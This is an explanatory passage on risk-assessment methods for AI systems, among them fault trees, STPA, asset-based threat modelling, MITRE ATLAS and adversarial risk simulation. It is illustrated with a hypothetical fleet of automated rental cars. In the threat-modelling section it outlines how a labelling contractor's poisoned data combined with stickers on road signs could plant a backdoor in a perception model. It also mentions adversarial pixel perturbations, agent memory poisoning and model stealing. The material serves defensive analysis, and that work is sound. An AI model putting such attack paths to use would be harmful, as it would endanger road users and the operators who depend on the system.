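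The calculated probability of a security failure in the quarry was about 78 percent. The paper reports that it would fall to 48 percent without the camera weakness and to 44 percent without the radio interference. Recalculating from the paper's probability tables gives about 61 and 25 percent instead. Radio interference matters more in both calculations, so the ranking of the two weaknesses is more reliable than the figures.

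The 78 percent is also a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed. The researchers took severity scores from a standard system for rating software flaws and divided them by ten to get probabilities. Radio interference scored 10 out of 10, so its probability in the network is 100 percent. But the scores combine how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does, and greater damage does not make an attack more likely. Experts estimated most of the other values. The researchers acknowledged that data were scarce and changed each input by 0.1 to see which ones affected the result most.

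The method is useful for the rental company because it can show where the fault tree's assumption of independence fails. Suppose the city has recently altered 5 percent of the junctions that the cars pass. At these, the perception block misses 20 percent of stop signs because the new signs look unfamiliar, and the cross-check misses 80 percent of its errors because the map is out of date. Elsewhere the figures are 1 and 6 percent. The averages are still about 2 and 10 percent, as in the fault tree, but the chance that both fail is now

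0.05 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.00857

Including the server raises the total to almost 1 percent, three times the earlier figure. Separate tests of the two blocks would have produced the same averages without revealing this increase. The analyst still has to suspect that altered junctions affect both blocks, because the network's calculations include only the arrows that someone has drawn.

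### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

In the early 2000s, the American engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she later developed with John Thomas, puts this idea into practice. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid, the part of the system that the analysis covers, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss.
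2. Draw who or what controls each part, with commands going down and feedback coming back up.
3. Work out when each command would be unsafe.
4. Find the reasons why somebody might give an unsafe command, or why a necessary one might not arrive.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each has a process model, its picture of what it controls, and many unsafe commands come from a wrong picture. For the control room's "stop" command, the third step might produce this table:

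| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A car drives towards a flooded underpass, and the operator does nothing |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The operator stops a car on a level crossing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car stops after entering the water |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The operator releases the car while a passenger is getting out |

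In the fourth step, the analyst asks why a competent operator would stop a car on a level crossing. Perhaps the screen shows where the car was ten seconds ago, so the operator misjudges its position even though nothing has broken. The company could display the age of each position or block the stop command near level crossings.

### Parts or control?

Supporters of Leveson's approach think component-based methods focus on the wrong causes of accidents. Axelsson argues that many losses come from normal interactions between people, organisations and machines. Managers under pressure to save money may gradually reduce safety margins until an ordinary variation causes an accident. Khlaaf adds that a system can cause harm even when it works as its designers intended, so meeting the specification does not prove that it is safe.

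Defenders of component-based analysis can reply that parts do break and that a fault tree lets a company compare risks, whereas Leveson's approach discourages estimating probabilities. Axelsson favours Leveson's approach but admits that analysts often face an overwhelming number of possible risks and, without numbers, set priorities ad hoc. He also notes that control-based analysis needs a clear description of the whole system, but independent owners may not want to share commercial details. The diagram used in the analysis is also static, although systems may join and leave during operation.

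The disagreement depends partly on whether useful probabilities exist. A lidar's maker may have records of thousands of worn-out motors, but nobody has comparable records of how often a map supplier redefines a speed limit. Axelsson thinks guessing such figures is often counterproductive.

### A harm with no broken part

To compare the approaches, suppose the mobile network operator switches off its masts in one district for ten minutes of maintenance at night, as its contract allows. Forty rental cars lose contact with the control room and stop within ten seconds, as the specification requires. Several of them block the road to the hospital, so an ambulance arrives eight minutes late. The patient dies, even though the sensors, the model, the network and the staff all met their specifications.

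The company's FMEA already has a row for a lost connection, but it lists stopping the car as the protection. A careful analyst might ask how a stopped car affects other people, but would have little reason to imagine forty cars stopping together, because the table covers one component of one car at a time.

A fault tree can represent this accident only if someone has already chosen "ambulance delayed" as the starting point. The causes at the bottom would be planned maintenance and a correct stop, which do not appear in any list of failures. The analyst could estimate how often they coincide only after thinking to include them.

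An analyst using STPA asks when the command to stop would be dangerous. Two plausible answers are when a car stops in an emergency route and when it stays there too long. The analyst then asks why nobody moves the cars, and finds that the control room needs the same mobile connection that the maintenance has cut. The company could have the cars pull over before stopping, get advance notice of maintenance or pay for a second network.

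STPA does better here, though it could also miss the accident if the analyst listed only harm to passengers and pedestrians as losses. Rismani and colleagues accept that the method cannot force an analyst to be thorough, but they argue that a written list of losses at least lets others see what is missing.

The case also favours STPA because nothing in it breaks. If a lidar motor is wearing out, FMEA and the manufacturer's failure rates are more useful. The company could therefore use STPA to look for dangerous situations, and fault trees to compare the ones it has reasonable figures for. Before paying for a second mobile network, it would want to know how often the first one goes down.

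### Limits on where a system may operate

Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain, an idea from automated driving, to AI in general. It describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in city traffic or snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle for every use. Khlaaf considers the risk of a general-purpose model intractable to assess until somebody specifies an application.

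Her framework has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. The assessor works through combinations of these and records hazards. One example combines health care, end users, training data and race. The hazard is that a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because the training data did not represent it properly. Another hazard is a calculation error that makes a self-driving car accelerate out of control.

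The developer then rates each hazard for severity and likelihood, as in an ordinary risk assessment, and rates it again after adding protections. The categories make it harder to overlook the people who label data or the people a model makes decisions about.

Even for a single application, the sample categories allow more than 6,000 combinations, too many for an assessor to study each one carefully. Khlaaf also leaves open how to determine the likelihood of harm, which the ratings require. For the rental company, the most useful part is the domain's boundary. If the domain excludes heavy snow, the company can keep the cars in the depot when it snows heavily, without first estimating how often the model would fail in those conditions.

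### STPA for AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tested how well STPA suits AI by applying it to three systems. The first was a Dutch hospital's experimental alert for premature babies with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The second was a Canadian project on insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was the use of image generators to plan videos. The lead author did the analyses after talking to people who knew the systems. For the insulin project, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and developers.

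The team found that STPA's four steps worked for all three, but with changes. They widened the list of losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity, and they let the same component change roles. For example, the sepsis alert only gives doctors information if they may ignore it, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it, which makes its errors more dangerous. They also covered accidents caused by retraining or new uses that outpace the existing safeguards.

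In the sepsis case, this kind of analysis revealed that the training data might include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could partly learn to recognise the doctor's suspicion. It might then do well on old records but give little of the early warning it was meant to provide. Another hazard was that a doctor might trust an imperfect alert too much or misread it. Rismani and colleagues point out that a separate audit could find the model's accuracy acceptable and still miss this danger.

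The analyses produced 33 unsafe control actions for the sepsis alert and 47 for the image generators. This suggests that the method is productive and that teams will need a way to rank the results. The researchers found STPA more structured than FMEA for image generators, but this is a judgement about the process, not evidence of fewer accidents. The sepsis alert was still running in the background and doctors did not act on it, so the case could not show whether the analysis prevented harm.

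The team turned its experience into a guide called PHASE and revised it after trying it with graduate students. The guide recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their results, because each analyst chooses what to include. This would help the rental company, since its control-room staff would probably notice the ambulance that its engineers might overlook.

### Following an attacker from asset to asset

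STPA's control diagrams show who commands what, but a security team also needs to know how access to one part gives an attacker power over others. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chip maker Intel (2025), proposes a method for working this out. It divides an AI system into eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, training and design settings, the criteria for tests and monitoring, and the results of those tests.

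They then define nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset. Four are levels of read access, from seeing the whole asset to noticing only when somebody uses it. Four are levels of write access, and the ninth is the ability to make the asset unavailable. The distinctions matter because an attacker's power usually weakens as it spreads but does not disappear.

The dishonest contractor who labels some of the rental company's recordings can make only limited changes to them, since obvious ones would fail inspection. The contractor can also "contribute" to the dataset as a whole, which means adding data without being able to read the rest. The contractor can therefore indirectly influence the trained model through the dataset, and the cars' behaviour through the model.

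The security team compares such abilities with the requirements of known attacks. To use a backdoor, an attacker must at least be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the model's inputs. The contractor can contribute data, and anyone who can put a sticker on a road sign can change the inputs. The data team might consider a few odd pictures harmless, and the sensor team might think the same of a sticker that the current model ignores. When the company combines their findings, it can see that a backdoor is possible.

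The method also lets specialists contribute without knowing every attack on AI. A hardware engineer can report that a fault allows temporary changes to the model's parameters, and the team can match this with attacks that need such access. The Intel researchers have written software to do this matching. When somebody discovers a new attack, the company can compare it with its list of weaknesses without analysing the whole system again.

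Parts from outside suppliers are harder to assess because the company often cannot see how the supplier made them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend writing down, with reasons, what an attacker could have done to such a part before it arrived. Provenance records, a well-known producer, or wide use and study by other people could all justify more trust. Relying on wide use and study is sensible for a single company but can increase the risk for a whole city. If every company picks the same popular model, a flaw that its users missed will affect every company.

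The matching shows only whether an attack is possible, and it misses any weakness or attack that isn't on the lists it uses. The company still has to estimate how likely and how harmful each attack would be.

### What MITRE's ATLAS adds

Many security teams start from the attacks instead of the assets. MITRE's ATLAS (unrelated to the lidar test of the same name) describes the stages of an attack and common techniques for each, including poisoning an agent's memory. A team can take an attack from this catalogue and check whether each step would work against its own product. This helps engineers who know cars but have never considered, for example, how somebody might steal a model by querying it. Teams can also use the catalogue to add branches to an attack tree.

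Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues see two drawbacks to working this way. The team needs to know every part of the system in detail, which is often impossible when suppliers built some of the parts. It also has to examine the product again for each attack, and researchers keep finding new ones. The criticism is reasonable, although they propose a different method themselves. They present the two approaches as complementary, and an attack described in ATLAS can become an entry in their own list.

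A company using ATLAS also has to estimate an attack's likelihood and cost itself. The catalogue covers deliberate attacks, so a team that used nothing else would have no reason to consider the altered junctions or the delayed ambulance.

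## Putting numbers on the risk

To decide which protections to buy, the rental company needs to know how much each would save, not only which attacks are possible. It can estimate the saving in money with the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence. The formula worked well for the water plant, where the utility could compare the saving from raising the pump's motor with a builder's quote. But an attacker, unlike the river, might look for another way to stop the pump.

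### When the formula works

T × V × C gives a usable figure if four things are true:

1. All three factors refer to the same attack over the same period. (If several attacks can happen in a year, T is their average number.)
2. C is the average loss from the attacks that succeed.
3. Attackers do not change their plans when the owner installs a protection.
4. The losses from different attacks do not overlap, if the analyst wants to add them up.

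Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that terrorism risk assessments can fail on each of these points. He used examples from RAMCAP, a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security applied to infrastructure.

He called the three numbers subjective and ambiguous. Two analysts might both write V = 0.5 for a sticker attack, one meaning a single attempt and the other a campaign of three. If the attempts are independent, a 50 percent chance of success per attempt gives an 88 percent chance of at least one success in three, so the analysts disagree without noticing.

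The factors may also depend on one another. Suppose somebody jams the cars' lidars once a year, on a random winter evening, and it snows on half of those evenings. In dry weather 10 percent of attacks succeed, at a cost of €10,000. In snow 90 percent succeed, at a cost of €90,000. An analyst who averages each factor separately gets V = 0.5 and C = €50,000, for a risk of €25,000 a year. The correct average is

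0.5 × 0.1 × €10,000 + 0.5 × 0.9 × €90,000 = €41,000

Suppose a sticker attack is attempted once a year, succeeds 60 percent of the time, and costs €55,000 when it succeeds, whatever the weather. Its risk is €33,000 a year. Multiplying the averages therefore ranks the sticker attack above the jamming, even though the jamming carries the higher risk.

The formula still works if C is the average loss from a successful attack. Nine in ten successful jamming attacks happen in snow, so that average is €82,000, and 0.5 × €82,000 is €41,000. But the analyst has to know that snow affects both V and C, and a form with a separate box for each does not prompt anyone to check whether they are related.

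Overlapping losses are easier to handle. If one attack disables a car's lidar and its satellite receiver for the same day, the company loses one day's rental income, but separate assessments of the two sensors would count that loss twice.

### Attackers who change their plans

Suppose 60 percent of attacks on the fleet go through the perception block and 40 percent through the location block. Perception fails to stop 13 percent of the attacks it faces, and location fails to stop 10 percent. The share of attacks that succeed is

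0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 10% = 11.8%

The company then hardens the perception block, which now fails to stop only 7 percent of the attacks on it. By the same calculation, 8.2 percent of all attacks now succeed, an apparent improvement of 3.6 percentage points. If all the perception attackers switch to the location block, however, 10 percent of attacks succeed, and the improvement is halved. If only half of them switch, the figure is 9.1 percent.

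Even if a defense blocked every attack on perception, attackers who switched to location would still have a 10 percent chance of success. The formula, which assumes that each target's share of attacks stays fixed, would show a risk of only 4 percent.

Cox recommended a two-level calculation instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each protection it could buy, then chooses the protection that leaves the smallest loss after that response. The table compares the two methods for three hypothetical ways of spending the same budget.

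| Spending | Perception fails | Location fails | Success rate, fixed 60/40 split | Success rate, attackers pick the weaker block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 10% | 11.8% | 13% |
| Perception only | 7% | 10% | 8.2% | 10% |
| Location only | 13% | 4% | 9.4% | 13% |
| Some on each | 9% | 9% | 9.0% | 9% |

If a fixed share of attacks targets each block, the company would spend everything on perception. If attackers pick the weaker block, it should spend some on each. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, because some lack the skill to switch targets and others do not know which block is weaker.

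### Attackers who know more than the defender

The two-level method requires the defender to predict the attacker's best response, which is difficult if the attacker has better information. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if nobody had prepared for it. The defender can prepare thoroughly for one attack, reducing the deaths from it to 100,000, or less thoroughly for both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B is the attacker's better option, the conventional analysis recommends preparing for B alone.

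But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Preparing for B alone then saves an average of

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

and preparing for both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The conventional analysis leads to the worse option, even though both of its probabilities were correct. If the attacker's research could change those probabilities only slightly, preparing for B alone would be the better option.

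Someone who can privately test stickers on a copy of the rental company's perception model is in the same position. When a defender does not know what an attacker can find out, Brown and Cox suggest listing all the attack probabilities consistent with the known facts. The defender then chooses the protection with the smallest expected loss in the worst of these cases.

Publishing a risk estimate can make it wrong. If the defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who sees the ranking might choose the third, because the defender has prepared for the top two and the bottom two are unlikely to work.

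Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who had defended expected consequences as "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim.

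Their logic is sound, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can choose the wrong protection, not how often it does. The criticism also depends on an attacker who does research, so the company can keep using the formula with ordinary failure records for snow, dirt and worn-out motors.

### A simulation with an attacker in it

Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) give a practical answer to several of these objections in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*. They replace the single multiplication with a simulation and illustrate it with a simplified real case of a company that rents out automated cars. Like the imaginary fleet described earlier, these cars have perception, location and decision blocks.

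The analyst draws the system as blocks joined by links along which an attack can travel. Outsiders can attack the perception and location blocks directly, but they can reach the decision block only through one of those two.

For each type of attack, the analyst estimates the probability of each entry point. One type is denial of service, in which criminals infect a device such as a traffic light, use it to reach the cars, lock the customers out and demand a ransom. On average, an estimated 4 in 13 of these attacks enter through perception alone, 8 in 13 through location alone and 1 in 13 through both.

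Without extra protection, the perception block fails to stop an average of 90 percent of these attacks. The decision block fails to stop 89 percent of those that reach it from perception. The analyst enters each figure as a range of plausible values.

The simulation randomly determines where the attack enters, then whether the block there fails, then whether the attack passes to the next block. With the averages above, an attack that enters through perception reaches the decision block 80 percent of the time. Software patching, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning together lower this to about 0.15 percent.

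**Simulated losses.** The program randomly draws the financial damage, the damage to equipment and the hours out of service. It adds up the repair costs of the affected blocks but counts only the longest outage, to avoid double counting. It repeats this for every attack in a simulated year, and simulates 10,000 years.

For targeted attacks, the entry probabilities come from a model of what the attacker wants. In the fleet case, the attackers are a cyberterrorist group that seeks notoriety and a criminal gang that wants to sell stolen data. Both try to avoid detection. Each attacker knows which protections the company has installed and chooses the option with the highest expected benefit. The options include attacking either of two competing companies. The company does not know exactly how attackers value success or how likely they think it is, so the program simulates the choice 10,000 times,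 drawing these values at random each time. If the attacker chose to attack the perception block in 3,000 of the runs, the company would put the probability of that attack at 30 percent.

The program makes these choices again for each set of protections, so T changes when the defences change. For example, the cyberterrorists believe that an attack to mislead the perception model has a 75 percent chance of success against an unprotected fleet. If the company installs a module that makes its models more robust, the cyberterrorists lower their estimate to 15 percent, and other targets become more attractive.

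This answers Cox's objection about adaptation if real attackers behave like the modelled ones, but it only partly answers the objection about information. The random draws allow for uncertainty about the attacker, but only within the range the defender considers plausible. An attacker's private tests would affect the result only if someone had included them in the model.

In the fleet case, the attackers also cannot choose not to attack. A deterred attacker targets a competitor instead, and the program records a loss of zero. That is reasonable for a company choosing its own protections, but a city assessing the safety of its streets would have to count the competitor's losses too.

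### Failure rates from robustness curves

The chance that a block fails to stop an attack is often a guess. For a machine-learning model, developers can measure something close to it by attacking the model at increasing intensity and plotting how often it still gives the right answer. This produces a separate robustness curve for each defence, which Camacho and colleagues call a security evaluation curve.

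Camacho and colleagues reproduce curves for a model that reads handwritten digits. The attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, and the size of the change is the attack's intensity. At an intensity of 0.06, the undefended model reads about 87 percent of digits correctly, and with any one of three defences it reads about 93 percent correctly. The estimated failure rates are therefore 13 and 7 percent, which are the figures used for the perception block in the earlier example.

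To use such a curve, the analyst chooses the type of attack and the greatest intensity the attacker could achieve, then reads off the defence's failure rate. The analyst should also allow for uncertainty in that rate, for instance with a probability distribution that peaks at 7 percent.

This is much better than a guess, but each curve describes one model and one kind of attack. If an attacker changes the method, a different curve applies, which the developers may never have measured. Like other laboratory results, a curve may not hold on a real road, partly because it is based on wrong answers for single images.

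In the fleet case, Camacho and colleagues assumed that perception fails to stop 96 percent of the cyberterrorists' attacks without the robustness module and 2.5 percent with it. They used these figures instead of the digit model's values. The assumed failure rate falls by a factor of 38, while the curve suggests that a defence roughly halves it.

### What the simulation found for the fleet

The main result is the 95 percent value at risk, the annual loss that the company would exceed in only 5 percent of years. If the 10,000 simulated years are sorted from the smallest loss to the largest, it is roughly the 9,500th loss, though Camacho and colleagues read it from a smooth curve fitted to the losses. Before any new protection, the value at risk was €1.32 million.

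The company had €3,400 to spend and had to buy at least basic insurance against equipment damage. It could add a firewall for €1,250, the robustness module for €300 and the patching package for €1,750, or choose better insurance. Of the 16 possible combinations, 12 were affordable, and these three did best:

| Protections | Cost | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, robustness module, patching package | €2,300 | €22,835 |
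| Better insurance, firewall, robustness module | €2,950 | €43,919 |
| Basic insurance, firewall, robustness module | €1,800 | €48,186 |

The best set reduced the value at risk by more than 95 percent, to €59,520. All three protections with basic insurance would have cost €3,450, which was €50 over the budget, so the program never evaluated that combination. A company that got this result should check whether it could raise the budget by €50.

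Camacho and colleagues also give the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, which value at risk does not measure. It was €1.498 million before the protections and €72,756 after. The first figure is only 13 percent above the value at risk, partly because the distributions they chose make extreme losses very rare. One corrupted update to every car could cost far more than an ordinary bad year. *Cyber Risk Quantification for Adversarial Machine Learning Attack* also includes such rare, very expensive outcomes in what an assessment of attacks on AI should cover.

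### Which inputs were data

The fleet results depend on dozens of inputs, and only a few came from data:

- The fleet faces an average of 32 denial-of-service attacks a year. This is the number of American transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022.
- It faces 2.75 attacks a year through its suppliers. The figure comes from accidents involving one car brand's driver-assistance system, on the assumption that attackers could exploit the same weakness about as often.
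- The cyberterrorists count each death as worth €6 million, based on an estimate for Spain of how much people value a reduction in the risk of death.

Most of the remaining figures were judgements by two members of the research team, one an expert in cybersecurity and the other in financial planning. They estimated, for example, that the cyberterrorists would make four targeted attacks a year and the gang three. Some costs and other values came from public sources.

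The first figure on the list is the weakest because it counts victims across a whole sector, while the simulation uses it as the number of attacks on one company. The paper's inputs imply that, without extra protection, about 29 of the 32 attempted attacks succeed each year and cause average financial damage of roughly €600,000. With one attempted attack a year, the damage would be about €19,000.

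Much of the improvement also depends on the experts' assumption that the patching package reduces the perception block's failure rate against these attacks from 90 to 5 percent, with a similar effect on location. On that assumption, successful attacks fall from about 29 a year to 1.5. If the package works less well than the experts thought, the €59,520 estimate is too low.

The paper also doesn't make clear whether the €1.32 million loss is for one car or for the fleet. It gives insurance and downtime costs per vehicle, but 32 attacks a year looks like a figure for a company.

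The owner's losses include only financial damage, damaged equipment and downtime, even though the cyberterrorists expect a successful attack on an unprotected perception model to kill about 25 people. At €6 million per death, one death would cost more than four times the original value at risk. The results may help a rental company compare its expenses, but a regulator should not treat them as a measure of the danger to the public.

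The researchers changed how strongly the company dislikes large losses, and the same set of protections still ranked first, which suggests that the ranking does not depend on that preference. To test the ranking properly, the company should also vary the number of attacks and the effect of each protection, because these inputs have the weakest support. This would be quick, since evaluating all 12 combinations took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop.

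The paper by Camacho and colleagues appeared as a preprint in January 2024. In February 2026, its public record still showed only that first version and no journal reference. A published version with different figures may exist elsewhere.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment since the Apollo space programme, most prominently for nuclear power plants. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combine the probabilities of the steps, often using fault trees. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to general-purpose AI systems.

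Wisakanto and colleagues give two reasons why the traditional method does not transfer directly to AI. First, an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with their own failure rates. Second, an AI system's decision rules change with retraining and new releases, and it may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

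The assessor starts with aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it has access to. The assessor then traces how each aspect could lead to harm in society and records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The method estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. For example, an assessor might put the likelihood of an accident between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 a year, and the damage between €1 million and €10 million. The expected annual loss then lies between €10,000 and €1 million. A range this wide reflects the uncertainty when there are few data, but it can distinguish only between risks that are very far apart. It could not have helped the rental company choose between expected losses of €22,835 and €43,919.

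The two methods suit different decisions. Camacho and colleagues' method helps an owner with a particular system, a short list of attackers and a budget. Wisakanto and colleagues' method helps developers and regulators look for serious dangers in a system with thousands of uses, where most of the possible attackers and accidents have not yet been identified. Both methods let people point to an assumption and ask for a better one.

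### Severity scores

Security teams often need a number within hours of learning about a flaw, too soon to run a simulation. They commonly use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The scores help a team decide which of 50 patches to install first. El Hachem and colleagues took the probabilities in their quarry model from CVSS scores.

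CVSS can score a flaw in an AI product much as it scores one in any other product, especially when the flaw leads to stolen data. A single score is harder to assign to an image model's vulnerability to adversarial stickers, because the harm depends on the product that uses the model.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argued that AI still had no scoring system comparable to those in cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act sorts uses into broad risk categories but does not rank technical flaws, and the US government's voluntary AI risk framework gives no formula for a score. The system proposed in *CORTEX* draws on more than 1,200 recorded incidents and sorts failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. It multiplies likelihood by impact, then adjusts the result for the context, the applicable rules, technical exposure, the place of use and the risk that remains after protections. A simulation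 shows how much the score could vary.

This covers more of what matters for AI than CVSS does, including changes in a model's performance over time. But incident records count reported failures without measuring how often failures happen per system in use. If one type of product causes 100 incidents among a million users and another causes ten among a thousand, the second is 100 times as risky per user, although the first has ten times as many incidents.

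A combined score is also hard to interpret. Two flaws with the same expected harm can receive different scores because different rules apply to them. A compliance officer may want that, but an engineer who wants to prevent the most harm needs the probability and the damage separately. The score also has no unit, so the company cannot compare a drop from 8 to 6 with the price of a protection.

*CENTRY* (2026) stays closer to expected loss. It calculates risk from the probability and consequences of each outcome, then gives every component of the AI system a risk budget, which limits how much risk that component may contribute. Each component's contribution is difficult to determine. In the earlier fault tree, perfecting either the perception block or the location block's cross-check would have removed the same two thirds of the risk. If the company assigned each block all the risk that perfecting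 it alone would remove, it would count the same accidents twice.

### Useful numbers or false precision?

The usual alternative to calculation is a risk matrix, a grid in which an analyst rates likelihood and severity with words such as "likely" and "major". *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019), the basis for the work by Camacho and colleagues, argues that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. Suppose "likely" means 10 to 50 percent a year and "major" means €100,000 to €1 million. A risk with an 11 percent chance of costing €110,000 and one with a 49 percent chance of costing €900,000 fall in the same square, although the second risk's expected loss is 36 times as high.

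Numbers also make disagreements easier to settle. A colleague who thinks 32 attacks a year is absurd can enter 1 instead and see what changes. A risk described only as "likely" is much harder to dispute. Camacho and colleagues admit that their method is technical and takes a lot of work, but they think the possible losses justify the effort.

However, a precise result can hide how little anyone knew at the start. The figure of €59,520 looks exact, but it rests largely on two people's judgement about attacks that few fleets have experienced. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' probability forecasts about other countries, fighters and political leaders tended to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

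Good performance on past data can also mislead. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of an American system for predicting international crises. Simple models came close to the system's target of 80 percent accuracy, largely by predicting that whatever had happened before would happen again. They missed every new conflict, which was what the users needed to predict. A model of attacks on AI could look accurate for the same reason until somebody invented a new attack.

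Brown and Cox want to replace the three-factor formula with simulation, optimisation and methods that work across a range of assumptions. The dispute is therefore mainly about which calculation to use and how far to trust the inputs. For the rental company, the ranking of protections is more credible than any of the amounts in euros, because an error in the number of attacks affects every option. If the ranking changes when a doubtful input changes, the company should collect better data on that input before spending much money.

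### Evidence that would calibrate the estimates

Estimating T would require companies to report how many systems they operate, for how long, and how many attacks they suffer. Thirty-two victims among 100 companies is a much higher rate than 32 among 100,000. Reports of failed attacks would also help, because the number of victims depends on both the number of attempts and the quality of the defences.

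To estimate V, the owner can commission attacks on the finished product, as in closed-track tests of cars, and let the testers change their methods after each failed attack. If 7 of 100 attacks succeed, the true rate could easily be 3 or 11 percent, so the testers may need closer to 1,000 trials for a more precise estimate. Even then, the result applies only to attacks as good as the testers' own.

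For C, insurers' claims and repair records would be more reliable than two experts' estimates. The records would also show whether extreme losses are as rare as assumed in the simulation.

The company can also check its forecasts against events. The fleet model predicts about 29 successful denial-of-service attacks a year without protection. If attacks occur at random at that rate, the chance of two months without a successful one is less than 1 percent, so two such months would be strong evidence that the estimate is too high. A forecast of one attack in 100 years is much harder to check. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that, analysts would need about 300 years of observation without an attack. They could get this by observing 100 similar fleets for three years.

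The attacker model requires a different kind of evidence. If several companies install the same protection at different times, researchers can see whether attacks on them decrease, move to another part of their systems or move to companies without the protection. Estimates from such data would need regular updates, because a new attack tool could change attackers' capabilities within weeks.
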